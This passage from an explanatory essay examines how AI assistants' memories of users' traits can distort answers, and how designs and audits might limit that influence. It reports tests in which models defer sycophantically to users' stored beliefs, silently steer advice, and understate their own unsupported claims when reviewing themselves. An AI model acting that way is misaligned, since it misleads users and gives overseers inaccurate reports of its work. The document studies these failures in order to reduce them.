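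Clause 7 relaxes the version given at the start, under which Dana's disorder could not affect whether the assistant urged emergency care. That version protects her if she has chest pain and the assistant is inclined to read it as another panic attack. But it would fail a user whose history includes suicidal thoughts, because the assistant would have to treat an ambiguous message as if it knew nothing. The one-way version requires only that

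Pr[urges care, given *t*] ≥ Pr[urges care, given no trait on record].

This may send some anxious users to hospital unnecessarily, which costs them time and sometimes money. Missing a heart attack is much worse.

Some questions will fall under more than one clause. "Would this job be bad for my sleep?" is about both work and health. Dana has raised her sleep herself, so the assistant may discuss it, but she hasn't asked it to consider a disorder she never mentioned. Software would have to make many such distinctions, and it would apply the wrong clause whenever it made a mistake.

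### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can't change root or system rules, and they can change user-level rules only by explicit request. Implicit signals, including a user's history, can also override guidelines. OpenAI adds that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level.

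Together, these provisions amount to a use limit that differs for different features of an answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that tone and style are meant to adapt to cues, whereas truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The table shows how the limit applies to several features.

| Feature of the answer | Level of the rule | Can the user's history change it? |
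|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of factual claims | User | No |
| Agreeing with the user for the sake of it | User | No |
| Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding | User | No |
| Expressing uncertainty | Guideline | Yes |
| Length and thoroughness | Guideline | Yes |
| Warmth and formality | Guideline | Yes |
| Unprompted personal comments | Guideline | Yes |

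The rule against sycophancy is close to the formal definition. Under it, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Phrasing replaces *t*, so the rule covers some of the new inferences that a limit on stored traits would miss.

Dana's vaccine question falls between two rows of the table. In OpenAI's example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. Promising that she will is a violation, because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. But calling a side effect "very rare" isn't a lie, and a model may shorten its answer for a user who seems to prefer that. It may omit the rate only if the number wouldn't materially change Dana's understanding. The drafted rule explicitly protects figures, so the model doesn't have to make that judgment.

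Recommendations are less clearly protected than facts. In another of OpenAI's examples, an angry user wants to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. In the preferred answer, the assistant recalls that the user has been saving for a home and suggests thinking about that first. The assistant uses memory to shape career advice, but it does so openly and relies on a goal the user had stated. The example doesn't settle what a model should do with a disorder it has only guessed the user has. A broader requirement to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential would count against silently steering Dana away from the job.

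OpenAI's strictest use limit concerns politics. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may offer information on subjects that interest him and general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. This root-level rule specifies the traits, the task and the feature of the answer that the traits may not affect. The user-level instruction to "treat all demographics equally" specifies only the traits. Recommending a lower salary to women would surely break it, but suggesting different recipes to people from different countries might not.

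These provisions come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, so answers are now supposed to depend on age. The August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on personalization.

OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to follow the commitment on personalization but doesn't require them to, so a career-coaching app could let a client's history alter its factual claims. The Model Spec also covers only the model, and OpenAI lists memory among the product features that lie outside it. OpenAI acknowledges, too, that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

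Google's rule is much shorter and can be read in two ways. Under it, Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health. Venkatachary adds that Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks, so the rule may mean only that Gemini shouldn't bring up Dana's health uninvited. Gemini could then still silently steer her away from the job. But an assistant that recommends a quieter job because it thinks she has a disorder is also acting on an assumption she didn't ask it to make, so the rule could also be read as a limit on use. Google could remove the ambiguity by promising, for example, that health information won't change recommendations on other subjects unless the user asks.

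The company already treats some unwanted influence as a defect. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" when Gemini relies too heavily on one thing it has inferred. Someone who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up may ask which socks to buy and hear only about running socks. Neither answer reveals a secret, so a limit on disclosure wouldn't prevent them. Users can correct Gemini, but it sometimes overlooks corrections. It may recommend a steakhouse a week after a user says they don't usually eat steak. Woodward notes that users can also regenerate an answer without personalization. Dana could compare the career advice with and without it, but she would need some reason to suspect that the two versions would differ.

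By default, Anthropic keeps health and similar topics out of Claude's memory, but this doesn't determine how the model may use the memories it does store.

### Instructions and partitioned memory

The easiest way to build a use limit is to write it into the instructions that a model reads before it answers. OpenAI gives the example of a shop's assistant instructed to follow a customer's stored preferences on style but ignore any that would affect substance. The preferences include a set phrase of thanks and a demand that the assistant grant any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant uses the phrase but refuses free shipping.

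In tests, models often fail to follow such instructions. Liu and Ding gave a model the 200 cross-domain leakage questions from PersistBench. They attached a note to each memory describing how much it should influence the answer, and told the model to acknowledge the memories without adopting them. It still failed on 42.5% of the questions. When Liu and Ding kept the notes and instructions but removed the memories that scored low for influence, failures fell to 25.0%.

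A more structured approach is to partition the assistant's memory by topic. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort each user's memories under headings such as health, employment, finance and housing. The answering model then read the same memories in these groups instead of as one long list. This was meant to help it recognize which group a question belonged to and ignore the rest.

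Across seven models, leakage between areas of life fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points with eleven fixed headings, and by 8.8 points when the sorting model could add its own. The more flexible version improved every model, though none dramatically. DeepSeek V3.2 went from failing 69% of the leakage cases to 55%. The models also became slightly better at using memories when they should, with failures falling from 23.3% to 20.7%.

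The partitions barely reduced sycophancy. Models deferred inappropriately to users' stored beliefs in 96.5% of cases with an ordinary list and about 95% with the partitions. The headings were unlikely to help much, because a mistaken belief about medicine is filed under health, the same section a model uses to answer medical questions.

Partitioning also works less well when a memory belongs in more than one group. Hannoon and colleagues found that leakage persisted when a memory was ambiguous or still related in meaning to another area. Dana's note that she sleeps badly before meetings is one such memory. If the sorting model files it under employment, the assistant will find it as soon as she asks about the job.

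### Choosing what the model reads

Instructions and headings leave an inferred trait in the text the model reads. Selective admission can keep the trait out by controlling what enters that text. Liu and Ding distinguish admission from presentation, which is how the system words and arranges what it admits.

If the model's input is the same whether or not the trait is on record, its answers have the same distribution and the use limit holds exactly, with *ε* = 0. But a trait can affect the input even after the system removes it. Suppose a system retrieves the ten memories closest to Dana's question, then deletes the one about her disorder. The model reads nine memories, but it would have read ten if that note had never been recorded. The two inputs differ, so the answers might too. The system can avoid this by filtering out protected notes before retrieval.

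Hannoon and colleagues tested a simple filter that admitted a memory only if its embedding was similar enough to the question's. At the setting they report, average leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, a much larger drop than with partitions. But the filter achieved this mainly by withholding most of the assistant's memories, and the models failed to make proper use of helpful ones in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

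Liu and Ding built two more selective designs. In both, a language model reads the question, the recent conversation and all the retrieved memories together. It first identifies whether the answer concerns the user, another person or the world in general, and whether the task is factual, a recommendation, planning or support. It then describes each memory, for instance as a preference or a belief, as current or out of date, and as well or poorly supported. Ordinary code, not the model, applies fixed rules to these descriptions, dropping some memories and placing the rest under headings that state how the answering model may use them.

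One design, called factor-compiled admission, judges each memory as a whole. When uncertain, it keeps constraints and current preferences but drops beliefs and unverified facts. This is sensible because wrongly ignoring an allergy is usually more dangerous than wrongly ignoring an opinion.

The other, permission-semantic admission, first splits a memory into parts. "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" contains a preference, which may guide a recommendation, and a factual claim, which may be false. The code then gives each part one of five permitted uses or excludes it. This is close to a use limit in software, but only exclusion is certain to work, because the system relies on the answering model to follow the headings for the parts it admits.

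### How the designs performed on MemSyco-Bench

Liu and Ding tested both designs on four tasks from MemSyco-Bench, a set of questions about how assistants use remembered preferences and claims. Each task had 300 questions.

- *Objective facts.* The question has a correct answer, and a stored preference might bend it. A user's fondness for a brand of phone, for instance, shouldn't change which phone has the longest battery life.
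- *Scope.* A preference applies in one setting, and the question comes from another. Someone who likes blunt feedback on their own writing may not want a blunt condolence letter.
- *Conflict with evidence.* A stored claim contradicts evidence supplied with the question, as when a memory gives one departure time and the timetable gives another.
- *Personalization.* A stored preference should shape the answer, and the model fails if it doesn't apply it.

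DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the answers, and a different model judged them. The table gives failure rates. The relevance filter is the researchers' version of an existing system that admits memories based on how well they fit the question.

| Task | All memories | Relevance filter | Factor-compiled | Permission-semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective facts | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Scope | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
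| Conflict with evidence | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Personalization | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| All four together | 46.2% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 37.4% |

Factor-compiled admission reduced the overall failure rate by 6.7 percentage points and permission-semantic admission reduced it by 8.8, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. These figures understate how much harm the designs prevented, because the overall rate also counts missed preferences as failures. Averaged over the other three tasks, the failure rate fell by about 11.5 and 13.5 points, respectively.

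The improvement was largest for objective facts, which a use limit should protect most. With no memory, the model's accuracy on these questions was 75.3%. Giving it all the memories reduced accuracy to 56.2%, and permission-semantic admission raised it back to 75.9%. The relevance filter didn't help, because a user's opinion about phones is highly relevant to a question about phones.

A further test confirmed that relevance is a poor guide to choosing memories for these questions. Liu and Ding had each method admit the same number of memories and presented them in the same way. The model adopted a misconception in 23.3% of cases when permission-semantic admission chose the memories, 31.7% when they were chosen at random and 44.3% when the most relevant ones were used. The same test on PersistBench found no significant advantage for the memories that permission-semantic admission chose, so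 the benefit may be specific to factual questions.

Neither design handled conflicting evidence well. Every version with access to memories, including two that arranged the admitted memories differently, was misled at least 82% of the time. With memory switched off, the model was never misled. Because that comparison removed every memory, we can't tell from it whether the conflicting note alone was responsible, but the admission systems evidently let most of the misleading notes through. If Dana shared a letter in which her doctor attributes her sleeplessness to a thyroid problem, an assistant with this weakness might still treat her as someone with an anxiety disorder.

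When Liu and Ding changed only the headings and grouping of the admitted memories, the overall failure rate moved by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. They compared only two ways of presenting memories, so others might work better.

These results come from one answering model, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the four tasks against human opinion. On PersistBench, where the researchers tried several models, permission-semantic admission reduced Qwen3.7-Max's leakage rate from 44.0% to between 14.5% and 18.0%, depending on the headings. It did not significantly reduce GPT-OSS-120B's rate of 64%.

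### What the restriction costs

Both designs made the assistant more likely to miss preferences it should have used. It missed an appropriate preference in 14.7% of the personalization questions when it read all the memories, compared with 22.3% under factor-compiled admission and 20.0% under permission-semantic admission. Liu and Ding had decided in advance that permission-semantic admission should reduce overall failures by at least 10 points without lowering accuracy on any task by more than 3 points. It missed both targets, reducing failures by 8.8 points and lowering personalization accuracy by 6.0 points.

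The value of this trade depends on what people ask. Permission-semantic admission prevented 24.7 failures per 100 objective questions and caused 5.3 per 100 personalization questions. If both kinds of failure were equally bad, the design would do more harm than good if users asked more than about 4.7 personalization questions for every factual question that a preference might distort. People who mostly want recipes and film suggestions may well exceed that ratio.

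But the failures aren't equally bad. A vegetarian who gets a recipe for beef stew notices and repeats the preference. Someone who gets a wrong answer because it suited their opinions has no reason to question it. This difference favours admitting memories strictly for factual questions and more loosely for everyday suggestions, which is possible because the system classifies the task before it selects memories.

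The results were more worrying for memories that should inform one answer and stay out of another. Liu and Ding wrote 180 paired questions that differed in, for example, the setting or the person concerned. With permission-semantic admission, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 35.6% of the pairs, not significantly more than the 31.1% when it read every memory. One possible reason, based on the records, is that the system classed 56% of the pieces of memory it should have restricted as ordinary context and excluded only 8%, although some of the reference labels may be debatable. Dana's rule requires an assistant to make this kind of distinction, because her sleepless nights should inform a breathing exercise and not a choice between jobs.

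### Controlling what is saved

A system can also act before there is anything to admit. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that software may need to read something without needing to keep it. When a user asks whether they have a meeting reminder, an assistant may have to read a notification with a name, a time, an office address and a phone number. The user asked only for a yes or no, but ordinary systems often copy the other details into summaries and memories that later steps can read.

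Purpose IR turns each request into a small program that specifies which information the system may look for, how it may combine the pieces and which results it may save. A small language model proposes the program's contents from the request alone, so the notification can't influence them. Ordinary code then builds and checks the program. Later steps receive the extracted values but can't reopen the original text, and the system saves a new record written from the approved results.

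Chen and colleagues prove a property that resembles the formal use limit. If two sets of material give the same values for everything the approved results depend on, the system saves identical facts from both. In the earlier notation, *g* is the saved record and *t* is everything else in the material. The proof assumes that the system extracts the values correctly and follows its program, and it can't guarantee that the program captures what the user wanted.

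On 1,200 test cases in three systems for running AI agents, Purpose IR kept unauthorized content out of the saved record 99.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% without protection. It preserved the result the user needed in 83.3% of cases, slightly more than the 80.5% without protection. The best alternative with comparable privacy preserved it in 55.9%. Restriction therefore doesn't always make a system less useful, at least when the request has a definite result.

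Requests with several connected steps were harder. The small language model and the compiler captured the intended meaning of only 194 out of 300 such requests. With a much larger model, the figure rose to 288. No version saved anything it shouldn't have, so the mistakes made the system less useful but did not expose private information.

Conversations with an assistant often have no definite result. If Dana asks for a breathing exercise, a system like this might save the name of the exercise that helped and discard her remarks about meetings, so that no later process could infer a disorder from them. But next month she might want the assistant to remember why she needed the exercise. When she just talks about her week, there is no request to determine what the system may keep. Limiting what the system saves also doesn't limit how it uses her remarks in the current answer.

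### Letting a trait change the tone but not the facts

Admission works well for the parts of Dana's rule that apply to a whole text. When she asks for an email to her employer, the system can leave out every health memory, so the draft won't depend on any of them. It can do the same for the job offer, because the advice is nearly as useful in a neutral tone. In a crisis, it can admit everything. To make these choices, the system only has to recognize the kind of request.

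The vaccine question is different, because clause 5 lets Dana's anxiety soften the wording but clause 2 forbids it to change the facts. Admission can't enforce both clauses, since a model that reads about the disorder may drop the figure, and one that doesn't can't adapt its tone. Instructions or headings could tell the model to adjust its tone and keep the facts, but those were the weaker methods in the tests.

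An assistant might solve this by first writing an answer without access to the trait, which would settle the facts, warnings and recommendation. A second step would receive the draft and the trait, and could change only the wording. The experiments described here did not test this arrangement, which would make answers slower and more expensive. The second step might also remove something while softening it, so the system would have to compare the two versions before showing Dana the result. Software can easily check that "one in 100,000" appears in both, but it is much harder to check whether the new wording makes the same risk sound more frightening or the same job less attractive.

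## How a use limit could be audited

To establish that an assistant follows a use limit in general, an auditor needs to compare many pairs of answers, because checking one rewritten answer against its draft covers only a single case. For each pair, a counterfactual audit changes one of the user's traits in the assistant's memory, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes.

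### A counterfactual audit, step by step

To test whether an anxiety disorder changes the facts a user gets, an auditor could write 1,000 factual questions, including Dana's question about the vaccine, and give the assistant a fixed set of memories about an invented user. The assistant answers each question twice, once with a note recording the disorder and once with an unrelated note of the same length. The unrelated note controls for the effect of extra text.

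Some of these answers would differ by chance even if the disorder had no effect. To measure this variation, the auditor has the assistant answer every question a second time with the unrelated note and counts how often the two answers given with that note differ.

The auditor then scores only the features the rule covers. For the vaccine question, the auditor checks whether each answer gives the correct side-effect rate. A gentler opening sentence doesn't count, because the rule allows it. The scorer, whether a person or another model, shouldn't know which answer was written with the disorder on record, because a scorer who knows may find the influence they expect.

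Suppose the facts change in 62 of the 1,000 answers when the auditor swaps the note, and in 21 when the auditor changes nothing. The excess is 6.2 − 2.1 = 4.1 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of comparisons as independent, the standard error is

√(0.062 × 0.938 / 1,000 + 0.021 × 0.979 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0089,

and the 95% interval is 4.1 ± 1.96 × 0.89, or about 2.4 to 5.8 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

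The sets aren't independent, because they contain the same questions, and a question with an unstable answer may change in both. If all 21 questions that changed by chance were also among the 62, a paired calculation would narrow the interval to between 2.9 and 5.3 points. If none were, the interval would run from 2.3 to 5.9 points.

Whether the assistant has broken the rule depends on the tolerance. If the rule allows an excess of 2 points, the assistant has exceeded it. If the rule allows 5, the audit is inconclusive, because 5 lies inside the interval. Failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence of compliance either. With only 50 questions, the same assistant would produce about three changes against one, which isn't a significant difference, and a company could present that as compliance.

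An average can also hide a concentrated effect. If 41 extra changes all fell among 50 questions about vaccines, the assistant would change most of its answers on that subject but still look nearly compliant overall. The tolerance in the formal definition applies to each question separately, so an auditor should at least report results by subject.

Counting changed answers works for facts because an assistant usually gives the same fact every time. It works badly for recommendations. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant recommends a job without the disorder on record and *p*′ the probability with it. Two answers without the disorder differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and an answer with it differs from one without it with probability *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other gives an excess of

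(*p*′ − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

In the case of Dana's job offer, the disorder lowered the probability from 70% to 45%, but the excess is only 10 points. If the probability had started at 50%, the excess would be zero no matter how much the disorder changed it.

For recommendations, the auditor should instead ask the same question many times and compare the rates directly. With 100 runs of each version, observed rates of 70% and 45% give an interval of about 12 to 38 points for the drop, a clear breach of a 5-point tolerance. Confirming compliance takes far more runs. If the observed rates were 70% and 67%, the auditor would need about 4,100 runs of each version before the interval excluded a drop of more than 5 points.

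The auditor also has to analyze the results for each kind of job separately. An assistant might steer anxious users away from jobs with public speaking and towards quiet ones, and its rate of recommending that users accept a job might not change when averaged over both kinds.

### An audit of answers about the 2024 election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the electoral process, and asked each one in 22 ways. One version was the plain question, and others added an instruction, such as "Explain your reasoning", or a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

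The researchers converted each answer into an embedding of 384 numbers and measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They compared only answers that the same model gave to the same question on the same day. This mattered because several models' answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September or 2 October. Only the October shift, in GPT-4o, matched a known update. An auditor who collected the Democrat's answers in August and the Republican's in October could have mistaken such a shift for an effect of party.

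Many answers also varied from day to day for no apparent reason, even though most of the models had no internet access and the researchers had set their temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. An auditor therefore still has to measure random variation when the temperature is zero.

All the models responded to statements about the user to some degree. Gemini 1.0 Pro responded most, GPT-4 was usually the least sensitive, and GPT-4o responded strongly to party affiliation. Cen and colleagues used questions about the electoral process, such as the date of the election, as a baseline because the user's identity should hardly matter there. Most models' answers varied more than this baseline when they discussed the candidates or analysed the election. Repeating an identical prompt would be a stronger baseline, because there are many more ways to describe a candidate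 than to give a date, whoever is asking.

The distances also can't show what changed. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the debate over healthcare to a self-described Democrat, it began with the Democrats' aims of wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it began with Republican priorities, including lower costs. The answers had similar content but differed in order and emphasis. A rule that protected only facts would probably permit this difference, but a rule that required the same framing for everyone would not.

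In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) returned to these answers to separate differences in wording from differences in substance. They asked people to rate how similar two answers were in meaning, counting tone, emphasis and framing but ignoring superficial differences in style. The study covered three models, 186 questions and 72 comparisons, each between two versions of the prompt given to one model. Because human ratings are expensive, people rated only 40 of the 186 pairs in each comparison. With five ratings per pair, this took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants.

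A language model can rate all 186 pairs cheaply, but its ratings may be biased. The method uses the human ratings to correct them. Suppose the model's average similarity rating is 0.80 for all 186 pairs and 0.78 for the 40 that people also rated, and that people's average for those 40 is 0.70. The corrected estimate is

0.70 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.72.

The human ratings set the level, and the model's ratings adjust for the 40 pairs being slightly less similar than the rest.

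Emmenegger and colleagues improved on this technique by learning from the other 71 comparisons how the model's ratings relate to people's. They proved that just stretching or shifting the model's ratings brings no lasting gain over the best existing version. A lasting gain requires a curved relationship, as there would be if the model and people agreed about very similar answers but disagreed about moderately different ones. In their data, the new method produced narrower intervals than the alternatives, so an auditor could reach a given precision with fewer human ratings.

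The same approach would suit a use limit. People could check a few dozen pairs of answers per trait for missing warnings or slanted lists, and a model could check the rest. But the auditor would have to add pairs of answers to identical prompts, because all 72 comparisons used different prompts and so can't show how much answers vary by chance. The researchers reported the width of their intervals but didn't judge the three models, because deciding when two answers are "meaningfully different" is a value judgement. A use limit would settle much of that question in advance by specifying the protected features and how much difference is allowed.

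### What swapping a label misses

Swapping a stored label won't show whether an assistant is using proxies, such as Dana's requests for breathing exercises. Designers of older automated systems had the same problem when they tried to make decisions fair by deleting protected traits from the data. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), deleting the traits doesn't work, because a person's browsing history or the name on their CV can still reveal them.

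Anupam Datta, the computer scientist who urged Nissenbaum to add use to her theory, worked on this problem in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts with the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for predicting from customers' purchases who was pregnant and advertising baby products to them. It then describes four hypothetical retailers.

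| How the retailer chooses who sees the ads | Does changing a recorded pregnancy status change the ads? | Do the ads go more often to pregnant customers? | Does the retailer use pregnancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads customers' pregnancy status in its pharmacy records | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly |
| It picks people who bought two products associated with pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion | No, it uses no such record | Yes | Yes, through a proxy |
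| It picks people by a combination of purchases that doesn't predict pregnancy | No | No | No |
| It uses the two pregnancy products, but also advertises to people who aren't pregnant and rarely look at ads | No | No | Yes, through a disguised proxy |

Swapping a customer's recorded pregnancy status exposes only the retailer that reads it. Comparing the ads sent to pregnant customers with those sent to others also exposes the retailer that relies on purchases of vitamins and lotion. Neither test can distinguish the retailer that ignores pregnancy from the one that disguises its use of it, because in both cases the ads are unrelated to pregnancy overall. These two retailers differ in how their programs decide who gets the ads.

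Datta and colleagues therefore examine the steps inside a program. They define a program as using a trait by proxy if some intermediate result is associated with the trait at a strength of at least *ε* and influences the output at a strength of at least *δ*. Both strengths run from 0 to 1. (This *ε* is unrelated to the tolerance in the formula for a use limit.)

For an intermediate result *X* and a trait *Z*, the association is

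1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

Here *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the two together, and *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Z*. The measure is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. It requires prediction in both directions because a complete purchase history can predict almost anything about a customer, including pregnancy. If predicting pregnancy were enough, any use of purchase histories would count as a use of pregnancy.

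To measure influence, the auditor replaces the intermediate result with a randomly chosen person's, keeps everything else the same, and records how often the output changes.

Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users have an anxiety disorder, and its memory mentions breathing exercises for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. The association between the note and the disorder is about 0.17. If the assistant advised against a job exactly when the note was present, the note's influence would be 0.28, because replacing it with a random user's would change the advice 28% of the time. Datta and colleagues described a proxy in one of their own tests as relatively strong when both measures were 0.1, so an association of 0.17 is relatively strong by that standard, even though it looks low for a note that four in five anxious users have.

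### Why no input-output definition is enough

Could a cleverer definition avoid the need to look inside? Datta and colleagues proved that none can meet four reasonable requirements if it considers only a program's inputs and outputs:

- If changing the trait as an input can change the output, the program uses the trait.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that always produces the same value doesn't stop the program from using the trait.
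- Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
- If the inputs contain no information about the trait, the program doesn't use it.

The proof uses three values, each 0 or 1. The trait, *z*, is present in half the population. The second value, *x*, is the result of a fair coin toss, and the third, *y*, is 1 if *x* and *z* differ and 0 if they match. A program reads *y* and *z* and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Changing *z* while keeping *y* fixed changes the output, so the program uses the trait.

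Since *y* can always be calculated from *x* and *z*, the second requirement lets us replace *y* with that calculation. The program then compares *z* with whether *x* differs from *z*. This cancels *z* out, so the program just outputs *x*, the result of a coin toss. The second and third requirements imply that the program still uses the trait, but the fourth implies that it can't, which is a contradiction.

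Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making their definition depend on how a program is written, so two programs with identical outputs can receive different verdicts. Outside tests are still useful despite the theorem, because a swap detects direct use and a comparison of outcomes detects many proxies. But no refinement of these tests can catch every use of a trait without breaking one of the four requirements.

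### Deciding which uses are wrong

Datta and colleagues leave it to people, such as a company's lawyers, ethicists and engineers, to review each proxy the software finds and decide whether its use is wrong. In a model that predicted which pupils would get poor grades, for example, time spent studying was a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered its use acceptable because studying plainly affects grades. In a model for targeting contraceptive adverts in Indonesia, low education was a proxy for religion, and they thought its use was potentially troubling.

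An auditor of Dana's assistant would have to make similar decisions. Her weekly appointment with a therapist is a legitimate reason not to schedule an interview for that hour, but not a reason to advise her against taking the job.

Once people had judged a proxy use to be wrong, the software could repair the model by replacing part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduced accuracy the least. This can work better than deleting data. When the researchers removed relationship status from a model that predicted income, the retrained model contained a new proxy for marital status, made from age, sex and investment losses.

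These tools ran on decision trees, linear models, random forests and rule lists. Software can break these models' calculations into separate steps. A neural network could in principle be written out in the same form, but the result would be far too large to search. The software could also miss many weak proxies that together had a strong effect. Months of conversations could easily contain such proxies, even if no single remark revealed much about Dana.

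### Looking inside a language model

Researchers have more recently applied the same two conditions to language models. They look for patterns of internal activity associated with a trait, then test whether those patterns affect the answer. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations that were alike except that one contained cues to the user's race, gender or age. Five open models then recommended films. The more a cue changed a model's internal activity, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was much weaker for cues that had little effect on the recommendations.

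The researchers then removed the pattern associated with a cue while the model was writing. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest version reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random pattern had almost no effect. Removing the cue's pattern often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But it was difficult to remove one trait's influence without disturbing another's. When the conversations contained cues to two traits, content associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in only seven of 18 settings, and content associated with the other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven.

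The experiment also can't show whether a model is responding to a trait or to a topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa gives a clue to their ethnicity but also brings up a holiday, and a model might recommend related films without inferring anything about the user.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model real conversations and asked it multiple-choice questions about user traits such as gender and education. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers that let a second copy of the model give the same answers without reading the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing those numbers changed the targeted conclusion about the user in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for random edits.

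If this worked for anxiety, it would help with the hardest case for a counterfactual audit, in which the model infers the trait from the question itself. The auditor could leave Dana's message unchanged, edit the model's conclusion that she is anxious, and see whether the job advice changed. At present the edits are too imprecise, because they also changed the model's other conclusions about the user 37% of the time. A change in the advice might come, for example, from a different guess about her education.

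Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on messages with explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, which is a reason to distrust detectors tested only on artificial examples. Auditors also shouldn't expect to find one component that represents a trait. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread across a model's neurons, and that different models emphasize different aspects of it, such as geography or language.

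### Changing the evidence instead of the label

An auditor without access to a model's internal activity can test many proxies by changing the evidence from which the assistant infers the trait. The auditor could open two sets of accounts with memory switched on. In one set, the invented user spends several weeks asking for breathing exercises and mentioning sleepless nights. In the other, the user has equally long conversations about gardening. Both then ask about the same job offer. Comparing the advice tests the whole process that leads from the original remarks to the advice, including what the system stores, what it retrieves and what the model infers when it answers.

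A difference would be harder to interpret than in a label swap, because much more than the trait has changed. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of an old conversation can affect advice regardless of who the user is. The auditor could add accounts that discuss sleep without any sign of anxiety, such as a new parent's, to see whether the topic alone has the same effect.

An auditor could also rewrite a user's question and compare the answers to both versions. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) presents a method for reducing how well a piece of data serves as a proxy, and suggests extending it to what people write to language models. Software might remove references to a social group or change a dialect into "standard" English while keeping the meaning. The paper leaves this to future research. Even with conventional data, practitioners must judge for themselves how closely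 a feature may be related to a group.

The version without the trait may not be neutral either. *DAIQ* (2025) studied models that inferred a user's demographics from a question alone. In examples where GPT-4.1 assumed the writer was a man, its answers to the unlabelled question were closer to those it gave when told the user was male than to those it gave when told the user was female. An audit that compared only "male" with "no gender given" might find little difference and miss the unequal treatment of women. It should therefore compare the possible values of a trait with each other as well as with a blank record.

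### Logs and self-reports

A log of the memories the assistant retrieved is easier to obtain than a thousand paired answers, and it can be good evidence that a note was not used. If the log contains all the text the model read, and the note about Dana's disorder isn't in it, the note can't have directly influenced the words the model chose. If the note is in the log, the log doesn't show whether it changed the answer, which is also a weakness of ChatGPT's memory sources.

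Asking the model what influenced it takes even less work. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), by Sun, Zhang and Sheng, tested how well models monitor themselves for a related failing, inventing things about their users. Twelve models each received three facts about each of 150 fictional people and carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. A model given the facts that someone was a software engineer and had a cat might describe a modern, minimalist flat. A separate model, which agreed closely with a human annotator, classified between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person as stereotypes or as having no basis.

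Each model also reviewed its own answers. Models that classed fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to have more classed that way by the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3-8B, for example, classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the negative correlation may be due to chance. Even so, the result gives a regulator no reason to prefer an assistant because it reports fewer problems.

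Self-reports were more useful for comparing one model's answers with each other. Sun and colleagues measured how well each model's reviews of its own answers identified the worse ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, and nine of the 12 were above 0.75. A company could use such reviews to decide which answers to examine first.

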